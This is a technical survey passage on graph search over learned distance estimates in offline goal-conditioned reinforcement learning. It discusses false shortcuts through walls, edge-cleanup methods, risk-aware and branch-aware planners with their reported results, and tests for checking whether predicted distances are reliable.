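For the edge through the wall, x is 2 and c is 44, because the agent loses 10 steps at the wall and then needs 36 to reach w19. Adding a penalty proportional to an ensemble's disagreement, such as βσ, to the mean distance gives the right weight only if βσ is close to (1 − p)c on every edge. A single β can't achieve this if c differs between edges. An edge with an equally good alternative next to it may have a c of only a few steps, while a collision can raise c by hundreds. The penalty also doesn't account for errors that all the networks share.

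Parimi, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Aware Multi-Agent Path Finding under Map Uncertainty*, calculate the cost of failure separately for each edge. Their planner guides teams of robots over a grid map on which some locations may be blocked. An uncertain edge costs

b · 1 + (1 − b) · D,

where b is the estimated probability that the edge is open and D is the length of the shortest way round it. Both terms count steps, so the formula needs no β.

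In the corridor, this formula makes the shortcut the better choice for any p above zero. That is correct in their setting, because the robots see neighbouring locations before moving, without error or penalty, and w1 lies on the real route anyway. For an agent that discovers the wall by pushing against it, the formula must also include the wasted steps.

The formula also depends on the rest of the graph. If the graph contains a second false edge, from w2 to w18, the detour around the first appears to take 6 steps instead of 36, and most of the penalty disappears. Parimi and colleagues' planner reduces this problem by assuming that neighbouring locations tend to be alike. When a robot finds one blocked, the planner also lowers b for the locations around it. In tests with up to 800 robots, the robots travelled less in total than with existing approaches on 96.3% of instances. But the planner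 receives a map that marks the uncertain locations, so the result doesn't show how to get p from a value network.

Every version of the penalty requires calibrated probabilities, meaning that edges with p = 0.9 work nine times out of ten. The probabilities must be calibrated on the edges the search selects, which is harder than being calibrated on average. Suppose 1,000 edges have p = 0.99 and ten of them are false, so the probabilities are calibrated on average. If a false edge saves 34 steps where a real one saves 2, the search favors the false edges, and the planned routes will contain far more than 1% of them.

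Some planners penalise rare moves instead. *Graph-Guided Safe Diffuser* (2026) adds −log P to the straight-line length of each edge in a maze, where P is the estimated probability of that transition, so adding the penalties along a route is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. But a move can be rare in the data because the recorded agent seldom had reason to go that way, so this penalty also discourages safe but uncommon moves.

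### Sparse Graphical Memory

An agent that can act in its environment can test edges directly, if there are few enough of them. Emmons, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Sparse Graphical Memory for Robust Planning*, therefore shrank the graph before testing it. Their planner drops a stored state if an existing node can stand in for it both as a starting point and as a goal. They call this two-way consistency. States s₁ and s₂ satisfy it if

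- |d(s₁, w) − d(s₂, w)| ≤ τ for every waypoint w, and
- |d(s₀, s₁) − d(s₀, s₂)| ≤ τ for every starting state s₀.

For example, an image of a bottle standing on a table looks like an image of a bottle about to fall off the edge, but the agent can't get from the falling bottle back to the standing one. The planner keeps both states because their distances to other states differ.

Replacing either endpoint of an edge in the graph changes the edge's length by at most τ, so a route of k edges becomes at most 2kτ longer when both endpoints of every edge are replaced. If every predicted distance is also within ε of the true distance, the new route's predicted length is within kε + 2kτ of the old route's true length.

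This guarantee is weak in practice. In one of their mazes τ was 5, so a 20-edge route of 40 steps could grow by up to 200 steps. The assumption about ε also excludes the most important errors, such as the 34-step error of the false edge in the corridor. If the full graph's shortest route goes through a wall, the guarantee only ensures that the smaller graph has a route of similar predicted length. The proof also assumes that the smaller graph contains the edges it needs, although the planner later removes some.

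Merging states also relies on the learned distances. If the network underestimates distances across a wall so badly that two states on opposite sides appear equally far from every other state, the planner keeps only one of them. That node then represents both places, and deleting edges can't separate them.

After merging, the planner connects each node to only its k nearest successors, with k = 5 or 6 in the experiments, so the maximum number of false edges grows linearly with the number of nodes instead of quadratically. In the last stage, cleanup, the agent picks random goals and follows the planned routes. Whenever it fails to get from one waypoint to the next, it deletes that edge and plans again.

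In the corridor, an agent that gives up after 30 steps would spend 70 steps on its first trip. From then on it would take the real route.

### How much cleanup helped in 2020

Emmons and colleagues thinned the walls of a point maze to provoke false shortcuts. Even after 400,000 steps of cleanup, Search on the Replay Buffer reached only 28.0 ± 6.3% of the goals with its dense graph, while they reached 100% with their sparse graph and the same amount of cleanup. They combined the distances from three value networks pessimistically in this maze, so the dense graph's poor result is a sign that a small ensemble doesn't remove the false edges at thin walls.

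A second test used camera images in a simulated maze called SafetyGym. The table shows success rates (%) for several ways of choosing the nodes, before and after a million steps of cleanup.

| How the planner chose nodes | Before cleanup | After cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 31.2 ± 3.8 | 64.6 ± 3.4 |
| Merging states that look alike | 31.8 ± 3.6 | 77.0 ± 2.5 |
| Comparing distances to the states | 33.6 ± 3.1 | 84.1 ± 2.0 |
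| Comparing distances from the states | 28.7 ± 3.2 | 86.8 ± 2.9 |
| Two-way consistency | 38.2 ± 3.8 | 92.9 ± 1.2 |

Before cleanup, every graph performed badly, and the differences between them were small. Most of the improvement came from trying edges and deleting those that failed, but how much a fixed amount of this cleanup could achieve depended on the choice of nodes.

Results were weaker in a large maze from the game Doom, where many walls look identical. A controller without a graph reached 42.7% of the goals, and graph search over randomly chosen states did no better, at 39.3%. The sparse graph reached 60.7% after 114,000 steps of cleanup, but only 26% of the most distant goals. Without cleanup, a graph of all 20,100 recorded images reached 35% of those distant goals, though it took hours to build. The sparse graph may therefore have lost useful connections.

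Emmons and colleagues also reduced false edges in the Doom maze without a second network. To estimate the distance between two images, they compared the frames around one with the frames around the other, up to 25 pairs in all, and used the largest predicted distance. Two walls may look identical in one frame but are less likely to match in several consecutive frames. This removed many false edges but not all.

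### The price of testing edges by acting

Cleanup deletes an edge after a single failure. Suppose the base policy occasionally fails on a real edge, so the edge works only 95% of the time. The edge then has a 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, chance of surviving 20 attempts. In the point maze, Emmons and colleagues allowed 30 steps for edges of at most 10, which makes wrongful deletions less likely. A planner could also count successes and failures and delete an edge only after several attempts.

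The larger problem is that cleanup can cause harm. In a simulator, a million steps of cleanup takes only computing time. If a real robot had one damaging collision every 10,000 steps, the same cleanup would cause 100 of them. Emmons and colleagues acknowledge that their formulation ignores damage on the way to the goal. An agent that learns only from recorded data can't do this cleanup until someone deploys it, when collisions may matter most.

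### Learned safety costs

One alternative is to predict the harm before travelling the edge. Feng, Parimi and Williams (2025), in *Safe Multi-Agent Navigation guided by Goal-Conditioned Safe Reinforcement Learning*, extend Search on the Replay Buffer with a second value network that predicts the total safety cost of travelling between two states. In their experiments, a step has a safety cost of 2 at the surface of an obstacle, falling linearly to 0 at a distance r. The planner removes an edge if its predicted length or its predicted cost reaches a cutoff. They also fine-tune the base policy to avoid high-cost actions, but find that if the cost limit is too low, the policy avoids cost at the expense of reaching goals.

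The test consisted of 50 difficult trips by a single agent in one furnished indoor scene. The table shows the average safety cost, with the success rate in brackets.

| Base policy | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 13.4 (96%) | 12.4 (90%) |
| Trained to avoid cost | 10.4 (100%) | 9.6 (100%) |

Here, most of the reduction came from the policy. The further drop from 10.4 to 9.6 is uncertain because the costs in each cell had standard deviations of 3 to 5. In another scene, search with the safety cutoff reduced the cost from 9.8 to 7.6. The advantage was larger with ten agents in the first scene, where the full method had an average cost of 13.9 and a success rate of 92%, compared with 27.4 and 62% for ordinary search.

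The safety cost is also an estimate, and it can be wrong for the same pairs as the distance. If both estimates are based on a 2-step trip through the wall, the predicted cost is at most 4, but an agent that pushes against the wall for 10 steps incurs about 20. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) describes a similar danger in exploration: a learned safety estimate can generalise from safe states to unsafe ones, so the agent keeps moving towards its goal when it is about to make a mistake. Feng and colleagues also take the graph's distances and costs from the ordinary policy but use the safer policy to follow the route, so the estimates describe an agent that moves differently from the one following the route.

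Parimi and Williams (2025), in *Risk-Bounded Multi-Agent Visual Navigation via Iterative Risk Allocation*, call deleting every risky edge overly conservative. A goal may lie inside a hazardous area, and one risky edge may be acceptable on an otherwise safe route. Their method keeps risky edges and limits the total predicted risk of all agents' routes to a user-set budget. For each agent, the search tracks length and accumulated risk, and it drops a partial route only if another route to the same node is at least as short and no riskier.

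To divide the budget among the agents, one version of the planner puts a price on risk. Each agent chooses the route with the lowest

length + price × risk,

and the planner raises the price if the total exceeds the budget and lowers it if some is left over. With a fixed price, this is the same kind of penalty as before, so it assumes just as much about calibration.

At the tightest budgets, a simpler version of Parimi and Williams's planner that only transferred unused budget between agents succeeded about 75% of the time. With slightly looser budgets, both versions succeeded almost every time. But the planner uses the network's risk predictions to check the budget. If the network predicts that a false shortcut is short and safe, the route can stay within the budget and still end at a wall.

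### Missing data and chance

The probability p can describe either the planner's uncertainty about a fixed fact or randomness in the environment. In the corridor, the wall either has a gap or it doesn't, and the planner doesn't know which. One attempt nearly settles the question, so deleting the edge after a failure makes sense. A random teleporter can also work half the time, but its next outcome stays uncertain however much data the planner collects.

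This changes what the agent should do after a failure. If the wall has no gap, trying again is pointless. But suppose each attempt to cross the edge succeeded with probability 0.5, independently of earlier ones, and each failure used up 10 steps. If the agent kept trying, it would need 16 steps on average, compared with 40 for the safe route, so deleting the edge after one failure would be a mistake.

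If a bad outcome traps the agent, it cannot retry the edge. Offline data can make such an edge look safe, because a trajectory in which the agent got lucky at a teleporter looks the same as one in which it followed a reliable route. Bae and colleagues call the resulting false confidence a path mirage. An ensemble trained on the same lucky trajectories may not reveal it.

### Branch-aware Graph Planning

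Branch-aware Graph Planning, the method of Bae and colleagues, looks for the places where recorded trajectories diverge and checks where they led. It builds its graph in four stages:

1. A Transformer, a network for modelling sequences, learns to predict the next five actions and states. The planner adds up the uncertainty of these predictions, with later steps counting slightly less, to score each recorded state.
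2. It selects the states with the highest scores, between the top 1% and the top 50% depending on the dataset, and groups them into 50 to 200 clusters. The real state nearest the centre of each cluster becomes a node. All other states join the nearest cluster.
3. A preliminary graph over these nodes uses the learned values as edge lengths. The shortest path in this graph gives the distance d(s, g) from a state to the goal, or infinity if there is no path.
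4. A second graph, with the same nodes, gives each edge a cost that depends on the goal, and Dijkstra's algorithm finds the agent's waypoints in it.

The cost of an edge from node v_i to node v_j is the average of

max(0, d(s_k, g) − d(s_i, g)),

where s_i is a state in the first node's cluster and s_k is a state in any cluster that recorded trajectories reached after v_j. If one of these branches leads to a dead end, its distance to the goal is infinite and the planner removes the edge. An ordinary graph sees only that the teleporter is close. This cost also takes account of where the agent may come out.

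The paper is inconsistent about this formula. The printed version replaces negative differences with zero, but in the text, edges leading towards the goal have negative costs, and an appendix adds a constant to every edge to make them non-negative. Which version is used can change the route. Suppose the agent is 30 steps from the goal, and a teleporter leads with equal probability to places 5, 10 and 60 steps from it. The differences are −25, −20 and +30. Their average is −5, which is better than the −2 of an ordinary edge that brings the agent 2 steps closer. If negative differences are set to zero, the teleporter has a cost of 10 and the ordinary edge has a cost of 0, so the ordinary edge is better.

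Bae and colleagues also restrict training to short segments. They cut each trajectory wherever it passes from one cluster to another and join three consecutive pieces into a window. The state and the goal always come from the same window, so the network learns only the short distances that the planner needs. This also prevents a lucky jump from affecting the values of states far from it.

### Results in the teleport mazes

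The table shows success rates in OGBench's teleport mazes, in per cent, averaged over five seeds.

| Maze and data | Best method without a graph | Graph-Assisted Stitching | Branch-aware Graph Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, navigate | 53 ± 2 | 39 ± 3 | 90 ± 1 |
| Ant, stitch | 36 ± 2 | 39 ± 3 | 92 ± 2 |
| Ant, explore | 53 ± 8 | 32 ± 2 | 93 ± 2 |
| Point, navigate | 45 ± 3 | 17 ± 9 | 99 ± 2 |
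| Point, stitch | 44 ± 2 | 6 ± 4 | 98 ± 2 |

These gains are far larger than the variation between seeds. Graph-Assisted Stitching also searches a graph, so searching alone doesn't solve the problem.

The ablations show which parts matter. They average the ant's success with navigate and stitch data.

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Full method | 91.2 ± 1.3% |
| Predicting one step ahead instead of five | 86.7 ± 1.3% |
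| No segment training | 84.4 ± 6.2% |
| Random nodes | 69.4 ± 4.2% |
| Distance to the goal directly from the value network | 46.8 ± 5.2% |
| Ordinary edge costs | 44.3 ± 3.6% |

Checking the later branches helps little if the distances from them to the goal are wrong. The new edge cost barely helped when the value network estimated these long distances directly. Segment training contributed less, but its benefit grew with randomness. When Bae and colleagues increased the teleporter entrances from two to four and collected new stitch data, the full method reached about 90%, roughly 10 points more than the version without segments.

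Training window length mattered little with HIQL as the base learner. With GCIQL, success averaged 79.6 ± 11.4% with three pieces per window and 48.5 ± 21.7% with ten, but the average for ten excludes the stitch data, whose trajectories are too short for windows of that length.

The main results use the best settings found for each dataset. In a separate test with the ant and navigate data, Bae and colleagues simulated a search over 60 settings. The expected success rate was 65% for the first setting tried, with a 95% interval from 12% to 88%, and rose to 84% after 200 evaluation episodes. An untuned version would therefore probably beat the best method without a graph, which succeeded 53% of the time, but it could also do much worse.

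### What the caution gives up

The planner treats a dead end as infinitely bad, however unlikely it is. Suppose a teleporter leads to a place 5 steps from the goal 99% of the time and to a dead end 1% of the time, while the safe route takes 300 steps. Avoiding the teleporter is worthwhile only if the user considers being trapped worse than taking about 29,500 steps. Some users would, but the method doesn't take this preference into account. Bae and colleagues report success rates but not route lengths, so their results don't show how many extra steps the agent takes to avoid risk.

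The method can also be cautious where there is no risk. Its uncertainty score covers actions as well as states, so an ordinary junction gets a high score if the recorded agent sometimes turned left and sometimes right. The edge cost then includes both directions as possible outcomes, although the agent can choose between them.

Branch-aware Graph Planning deals mainly with chance, and missing data can still mislead it. Its scores measure how much recorded trajectories vary, so they provide no information about a pair of states that no trajectory connects. For the ant and the point, the clusters come from a two-dimensional projection of the states. A cluster beside a thin wall could therefore contain states on both sides, and the planner would treat them as one place.

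## Testing whether the distances can be trusted

When an agent misses its goal, the cause may be a wrong distance estimate, a gap in the graph, an unreliable base policy or a change in the environment. The overall success rate doesn't show which, so a builder has to check the parts separately, starting with the distances and ending with whole routes.

### Exact shortest paths in a small environment

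In a small simulated maze, the builder can lay a grid over the free space, connect neighbouring positions wherever no wall separates them, and compute the shortest path between every pair of positions. The lengths of these paths are the correct distances to compare with the predicted ones.

Swaminathan and colleagues compared learned distances with exact ones for 100,128 pairs of positions in a U-shaped maze. They measured the rank correlation, which is 1 if both sets of distances put the pairs in the same order from nearest to farthest, and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Averaged over five trained networks, the correlation was 0.471 for CRL and 0.756 for their own method.

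The learned distances also correlated with straight-line distance, which ignores the wall, at 0.456 and 0.690. Much of each score may therefore come from positions that are close both in a straight line and by the shortest route. To isolate the effect of the wall, the researchers examined 2,336 pairs for which heading straight for the goal conflicts with the best first move. Moving in the direction in which the learned distance falls fastest was correct for 64.7% of these pairs with CRL and 70.9% with their own method, a difference well within the variation between networks. Without a planner, the two methods also had almost the same average success in this maze during training (0.846 and 0.847), so a much better ordering of the distances did not measurably improve control.

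Even a correlation close to 1 can hide false shortcuts. For n pairs without ties, the rank correlation is

1 − 6 · Σ D_i² / (n(n² − 1)),

where D_i is the difference between the two ranks of pair i. If a small share f of the pairs moves from the far end of the order to the near end, the correlation falls by only about 6f. In a graph of 1,000 nodes, 100 false shortcuts among the 999,000 pairs therefore lower it by about 0.0006 at most. In the U-shaped corridor used as an example earlier, the single false edge lowers the correlation over the 210 forward pairs from 1 to 0.975, although it sends the agent into the wall from half of the starting states.

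A low correlation is just as hard to interpret, because it depends mostly on distant pairs, which a planner with a cutoff never uses as edges. In *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors*, Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) measured near and far pairs separately in the medium PointMaze. Instead of a value function, they tested the straight-line distance between a world model's latents. Its rank correlation with walking distance was 0.97 near the goal but 0.17 far from it. A planner restricted to short edges could still work well with this distance.

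It is more useful to count the errors that create false shortcuts. The builder checks every pair of nodes with a predicted distance below the cutoff and counts those whose exact distance is far above it. Sakib and colleagues did something similar when they checked all 994,834 edges between neighbouring latents in their PointMaze graph and found that none crossed a wall. Because they checked every edge, they couldn't have missed a rare error through sampling, but the result applies to one maze and one model. A small test environment is informative only if it contains the features that cause false shortcuts in the real task, such as thin walls or corridors that look alike.

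### Contradictions between distances

Without exact distances, the builder can still check whether the predictions contradict one another by violating the triangle inequality.

Opryshko and colleagues sampled a million random triplets of states, and another million whose predicted distances were all below τ, the threshold in their penalty on long edges. The table gives the share of triplets with a violation and the average size of those violations, for three agents trained on stitch data in the giant mazes.

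| Agent and maze | All triplets | Average size, steps | Triplets below τ | Average size, steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIQL, humanoid | 0.2% | 585.7 | 13.4% | 3.1 |
| HIQL, ant | 1.3% | 587.8 | 9.1% | 1.2 |
| GCIQL, humanoid | 0.4% | 575.6 | 8.3% | 1.2 |
| GCIQL, ant | 5.6% | 574.9 | 8.2% | 1.2 |
| QRL, humanoid | 0.7% | 0.001 | 0.3% | 0.002 |
| QRL, ant | 0.7% | 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.002 |

The violations of 575 to 588 steps occur only with HIQL and GCIQL, and only in a small share of the triplets. They also overstate the errors in the learned values, because converting values to distances magnifies small errors at long range. With γ = 0.99, values of −99.9 and −99.999 correspond to 687 and 1,146 steps, so a difference of about 0.1 in value can produce a violation of hundreds of steps.

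Below τ, violations are more common with HIQL and GCIQL and rarer with QRL, but for all three agents they average only 0.002 to 3.1 steps. Opryshko and colleagues conclude that they don't materially distort the search for short routes. That conclusion is reasonable for small errors, but the restricted test can easily miss a false shortcut. A violation can't be larger than the longest side of the triangle, so with τ = 24 every violation in this test is under 24 steps, however wrong the distances are.

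In the U-shaped corridor, testing only triplets whose distances are below the cutoff of 3 steps misses the false edge from w1 to w19. The corridor's 21 nodes form 7,980 ordered triplets, of which 18 violate the inequality, by 18 steps on average. The false edge belongs to all 18, and no other edge belongs to more than one, so counting how often each edge appears in a violation would identify it immediately. But each of these 18 triplets also contains a distance above the cutoff, so the restricted test finds no violations.

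The count works so well in this example because every other prediction is correct. In a trained network, ordinary long-range errors also produce violations, so a high count is a reason to test an edge rather than proof that it is false.

Distances that satisfy the triangle inequality can still be wrong. Straight-line distances always satisfy it, yet Opryshko and colleagues found that a graph built from them formed false shortcuts when each node had too many neighbours. A quasimetric network such as QRL satisfies the inequality by design, so checking for violations won't reveal any false shortcuts it contains.

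### Running the base policy on sampled edges

An edge is useful only if the base policy can get from its first state to its second. To test this, the builder samples edges from the graph, puts the agent at the first state of each, and gives it the second as its goal, with a time limit such as three times the predicted distance. Plotting the success rate against the predicted distance shows how long an edge can be before the policy stops reaching the goal reliably. If success is high up to 10 steps and then drops, the cutoff for edge length should be about 10 steps.

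A second plot, against the true distance, helps separate two causes of failure. If the agent often fails at goals that really are 3 steps away, the policy is weak. If it reaches those goals reliably but fails at many that the network predicts to be 3 steps away, the predicted distances are wrong. Without a map, the number of steps between two states on an efficient recorded trajectory can stand in for the true distance.

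Eysenbach and colleagues used a related test in 2019 to find out why their planner beat semi-parametric topological memory, an earlier method that also searched a graph of stored images. Without search, the older method's policy performed better than theirs, so they examined the predicted distances. They treated a short predicted distance as a forecast that the policy would reach the goal, and measured the forecasts' precision and recall.

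Precision is the share of pairs predicted to be close for which the policy succeeds. Recall is the share of all pairs the policy can travel that the network predicts to be close. Suppose a cutoff keeps 100 edges, and the policy can travel 90 of these and 120 of all possible edges. Precision is 90% and recall is 75%. A lower cutoff usually raises precision and reduces recall, and the area under the precision-recall curve summarises performance across all cutoffs.

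Averaged over five seeds, this area was 22% larger for the distances of Eysenbach and colleagues. They attribute the gap to a mismatch in the older method, which learned distances for an agent that moves at random but then used a trained policy to travel the edges. A random agent may take a very long time to find a doorway that a trained policy passes through in a few steps. The planner needs distances that describe the policy it will use, so the builder should repeat this test after every change to the policy.

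The area under the curve depends only on the order of the predictions. Halving every predicted distance would leave it unchanged, even though a fixed cutoff would then admit much longer edges. The area also averages over cutoffs that the planner will never use. Precision at the chosen cutoff is more relevant to the builder.

The average success rate at one predicted distance can also hide why attempts fail. If the agent succeeds on 95% of its attempts at 2-step edges, every edge might fail once in 20 attempts, or one edge in 20 might never work. The agent can often recover from the first kind of failure by trying again, but the second kind leaves it stuck. Trying each edge several times distinguishes the two.

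Edges need to be tested more times when the environment is random. In the teleport mazes of Bae and colleagues, an edge that depends on one of a teleporter's three exits works a third of the time, so one failed attempt can't distinguish it from an edge through a wall. The probability that such an edge fails five times in a row is 13%, and the probability that it fails ten times in a row is under 2%.

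### Testing the edges the planner chooses

Testing on randomly sampled edges makes the distance estimates look more accurate than they are on the edges the planner uses, because the planner favours edges whose distances are underestimated (see "How a shortest-path search selects the wrong estimates").

Suppose a graph of 1,000 nodes contains 10,000 real edges and 100 false ones. A random sample of 100 edges has a 37% chance of containing no false edges, and otherwise it will give an estimated error rate of around 1%. Half of the planned routes could still cross a wall, which the builder would not expect from either result.

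In the two-room graph of You and colleagues, two edges falsely passed through the wall. If the graph had 30,000 edges, testing 300 at random would have had about a 2% chance of finding at least one of them. But the planned route used one of these edges in 33 of 100 tasks, so examining ten randomly chosen routes would have had about a 98% chance of revealing the problem.

The builder should sample starts and goals like those the agent will face, plan a route for each pair, and run the base policy on every edge of these routes. The builder should then delete the edges that the policy fails to cross and plan again, because the next route may use another false edge across the same obstacle. The test is complete only when the new routes contain no failing edges. Because it covers only the sampled starts and goals, a false edge elsewhere in the graph can remain until someone requests a goal whose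 route uses it.

When exact distances are available, the builder can also test the choice of waypoints without moving the agent. Swaminathan and colleagues drew 32 random candidate waypoints for each of 20,000 start-goal pairs and repeated this with five trained networks. They counted a waypoint z as correct if it lay on a shortest path from the start s to the goal g, meaning that the true distances satisfied D(s, z) + D(z, g) = D(s, g), and was closer to the goal than the start was.

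At least one candidate was correct in 77.7% of the draws. Choosing the candidate with the smallest learned total, d(s, z) + d(z, g), is a shortest-path search with a single intermediate stop. This choice was correct in only 28.6 to 33.0% of the draws, depending on the network, compared with 8.3% for a random choice. It was therefore wrong in more than half of the draws that included a correct candidate. Some of these errors may have been harmless, since a waypoint slightly off the shortest path also counts as wrong.

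Before the agent acts, the builder can also check each edge on a planned route to see whether any recorded trajectory made that move. In a task where a robot pushes a T-shaped block, Sakib and colleagues found that only 45% of the edges on their shortest paths followed a recorded move, and only 29% included a recorded movement of the block. The edges that jumped between trajectories typically shifted the block by 22 pixels, although no recorded push connected the two positions.

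Penalizing these jumps raised the success rate for goals 150 steps away from 30% to 71%. But an edge without a recorded move may still be valid. A planner that rejected all such edges could no longer combine trajectories, so this check is best used to decide which edges to test first.

### The largest hop on a planned route

Even when every short edge works, a new task may need one long edge for which the data contain no intermediate states. Opryshko and colleagues detect this with the largest-hop ratio. For a planned route through nodes p_0 to p_L, it is

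max[ d(s, p_0), d(p_0, p_1), …, d(p_L, g) ] / d(s, g),

the longest predicted hop divided by the direct predicted distance from start to goal. A ratio of 0.05 means that the longest hop covers a twentieth of the predicted distance. With a ratio near 1, the planner has hardly divided the trip at all. The calculation uses only the value function and the graph, so it takes no trial runs.

With GCIQL as the base learner, the ratio was 0.04 to 0.22 in six maze tasks and 0.46 to 0.62 in three robot-arm tasks. The search helped in five of the six mazes and added at most 2 percentage points to the success rate in the robot-arm tasks. Opryshko and colleagues suggest a dividing line of about 0.4. But no task had a ratio between 0.22 and 0.46, so any value in that range would have separated the two groups equally well.

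The sixth maze, the giant HumanoidMaze with stitch data, is the counterexample. Its ratio was only 0.112, but the search added nothing because GCIQL's policy couldn't control the humanoid reliably even over short distances. A low ratio shows that the graph's hops are short by the network's estimates, but the agent may still be unable to travel them. The ratio also didn't predict the size of the gain. It was lower in the medium HumanoidMaze than in the medium PointMaze (0.140 versus 0.217), but the search helped much more in the PointMaze.

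A false shortcut passes this test easily. In the U-shaped corridor, each hop on the route through the wall has a predicted length of 2 steps, and the direct distance is 40, so the ratio is 0.05, the same as for the real route along the corridor. The builder should therefore use this test to find gaps in the data, after other tests have shown that the short edges are sound.

The denominator causes problems too, because it is a single long-range estimate, which the planner was meant to avoid. If the network predicts 200 steps for a goal that is 1,000 steps away, a 50-step hop has a ratio of 0.25 instead of 0.05. Comparing the longest hop with the range over which the base policy succeeds avoids this error, but requires the trial runs from the earlier test.

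### From edges to whole routes

An edge success rate that sounds high may be too low for a long route. If each hop succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and the agent can't recover from a failure, a route of n hops succeeds with probability pⁿ:

| Success per hop | 10 hops | 20 hops | 50 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 36% | 8% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 95% |

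To finish 90% of its 20-hop routes, the agent has to succeed on about 99.5% of its hops. The builder needs about 600 independent attempts, all successful, to be 95% confident that the agent meets that rate.

If each hop works 95% of the time, letting the agent retry a failed hop once raises the success rate from 95% to 99.75% per hop and from 36% to 95% for a 20-hop route. This assumes that the first attempt did no damage and that the second is independent of it. The attempts are not independent if a wall blocks the hop, because both will fail.

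The builder should therefore also run whole routes and compare the results with this calculation. If single edges succeed 99% of the time but only half of the 20-hop routes do, something happens on the route that the edge tests didn't reproduce. One likely cause is how the robot arrives at each waypoint. An edge test may start with the robot standing still in a recorded pose, while on a real route it may arrive at speed or facing the wrong way. Starting the edge tests from states recorded during real routes would show whether this is the cause.

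### Telling the causes apart

A false shortcut and a newly closed door look alike at first, because in both cases the agent gets stuck at the same edge every time. The builder can tell them apart by checking the recorded data. If a trajectory once crossed at exactly that point, the environment has probably changed. The predicted distances won't show this change, so to notice it early, the builder can keep a fixed set of edges that once worked and have the agent travel them again periodically.

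| Cause | Symptom | Confirming test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| False shortcut | The agent gets stuck at the same place on every attempt, and the planned route is much shorter than any real one. | The edge fails every time, while other edges of the same predicted length work, and no trajectory ever crossed there. | Delete the edge and similar ones nearby, then plan again. If many remain, combine separately trained value networks or retrain. |
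| Disconnected graph | The planner finds no route, or its route contains one very long hop. | The largest-hop ratio is high, or adding nodes restores the route. | Add nodes, raise the cutoff or penalise long edges instead of deleting them. If the data contain no states in the gap, collect more. |
| Weak base policy | The agent falls, overshoots or gets stuck at many different places. | Success is low even on short edges that recorded trajectories travelled. | Train the policy further, or move the waypoints closer together if it is reliable over shorter distances. |
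| Changed environment | Routes that used to work begin to fail at one place. | A recorded trajectory crossed the edge, but the agent no longer can. | Delete the affected edges, collect new data there, update the value function and repeat the tests. |
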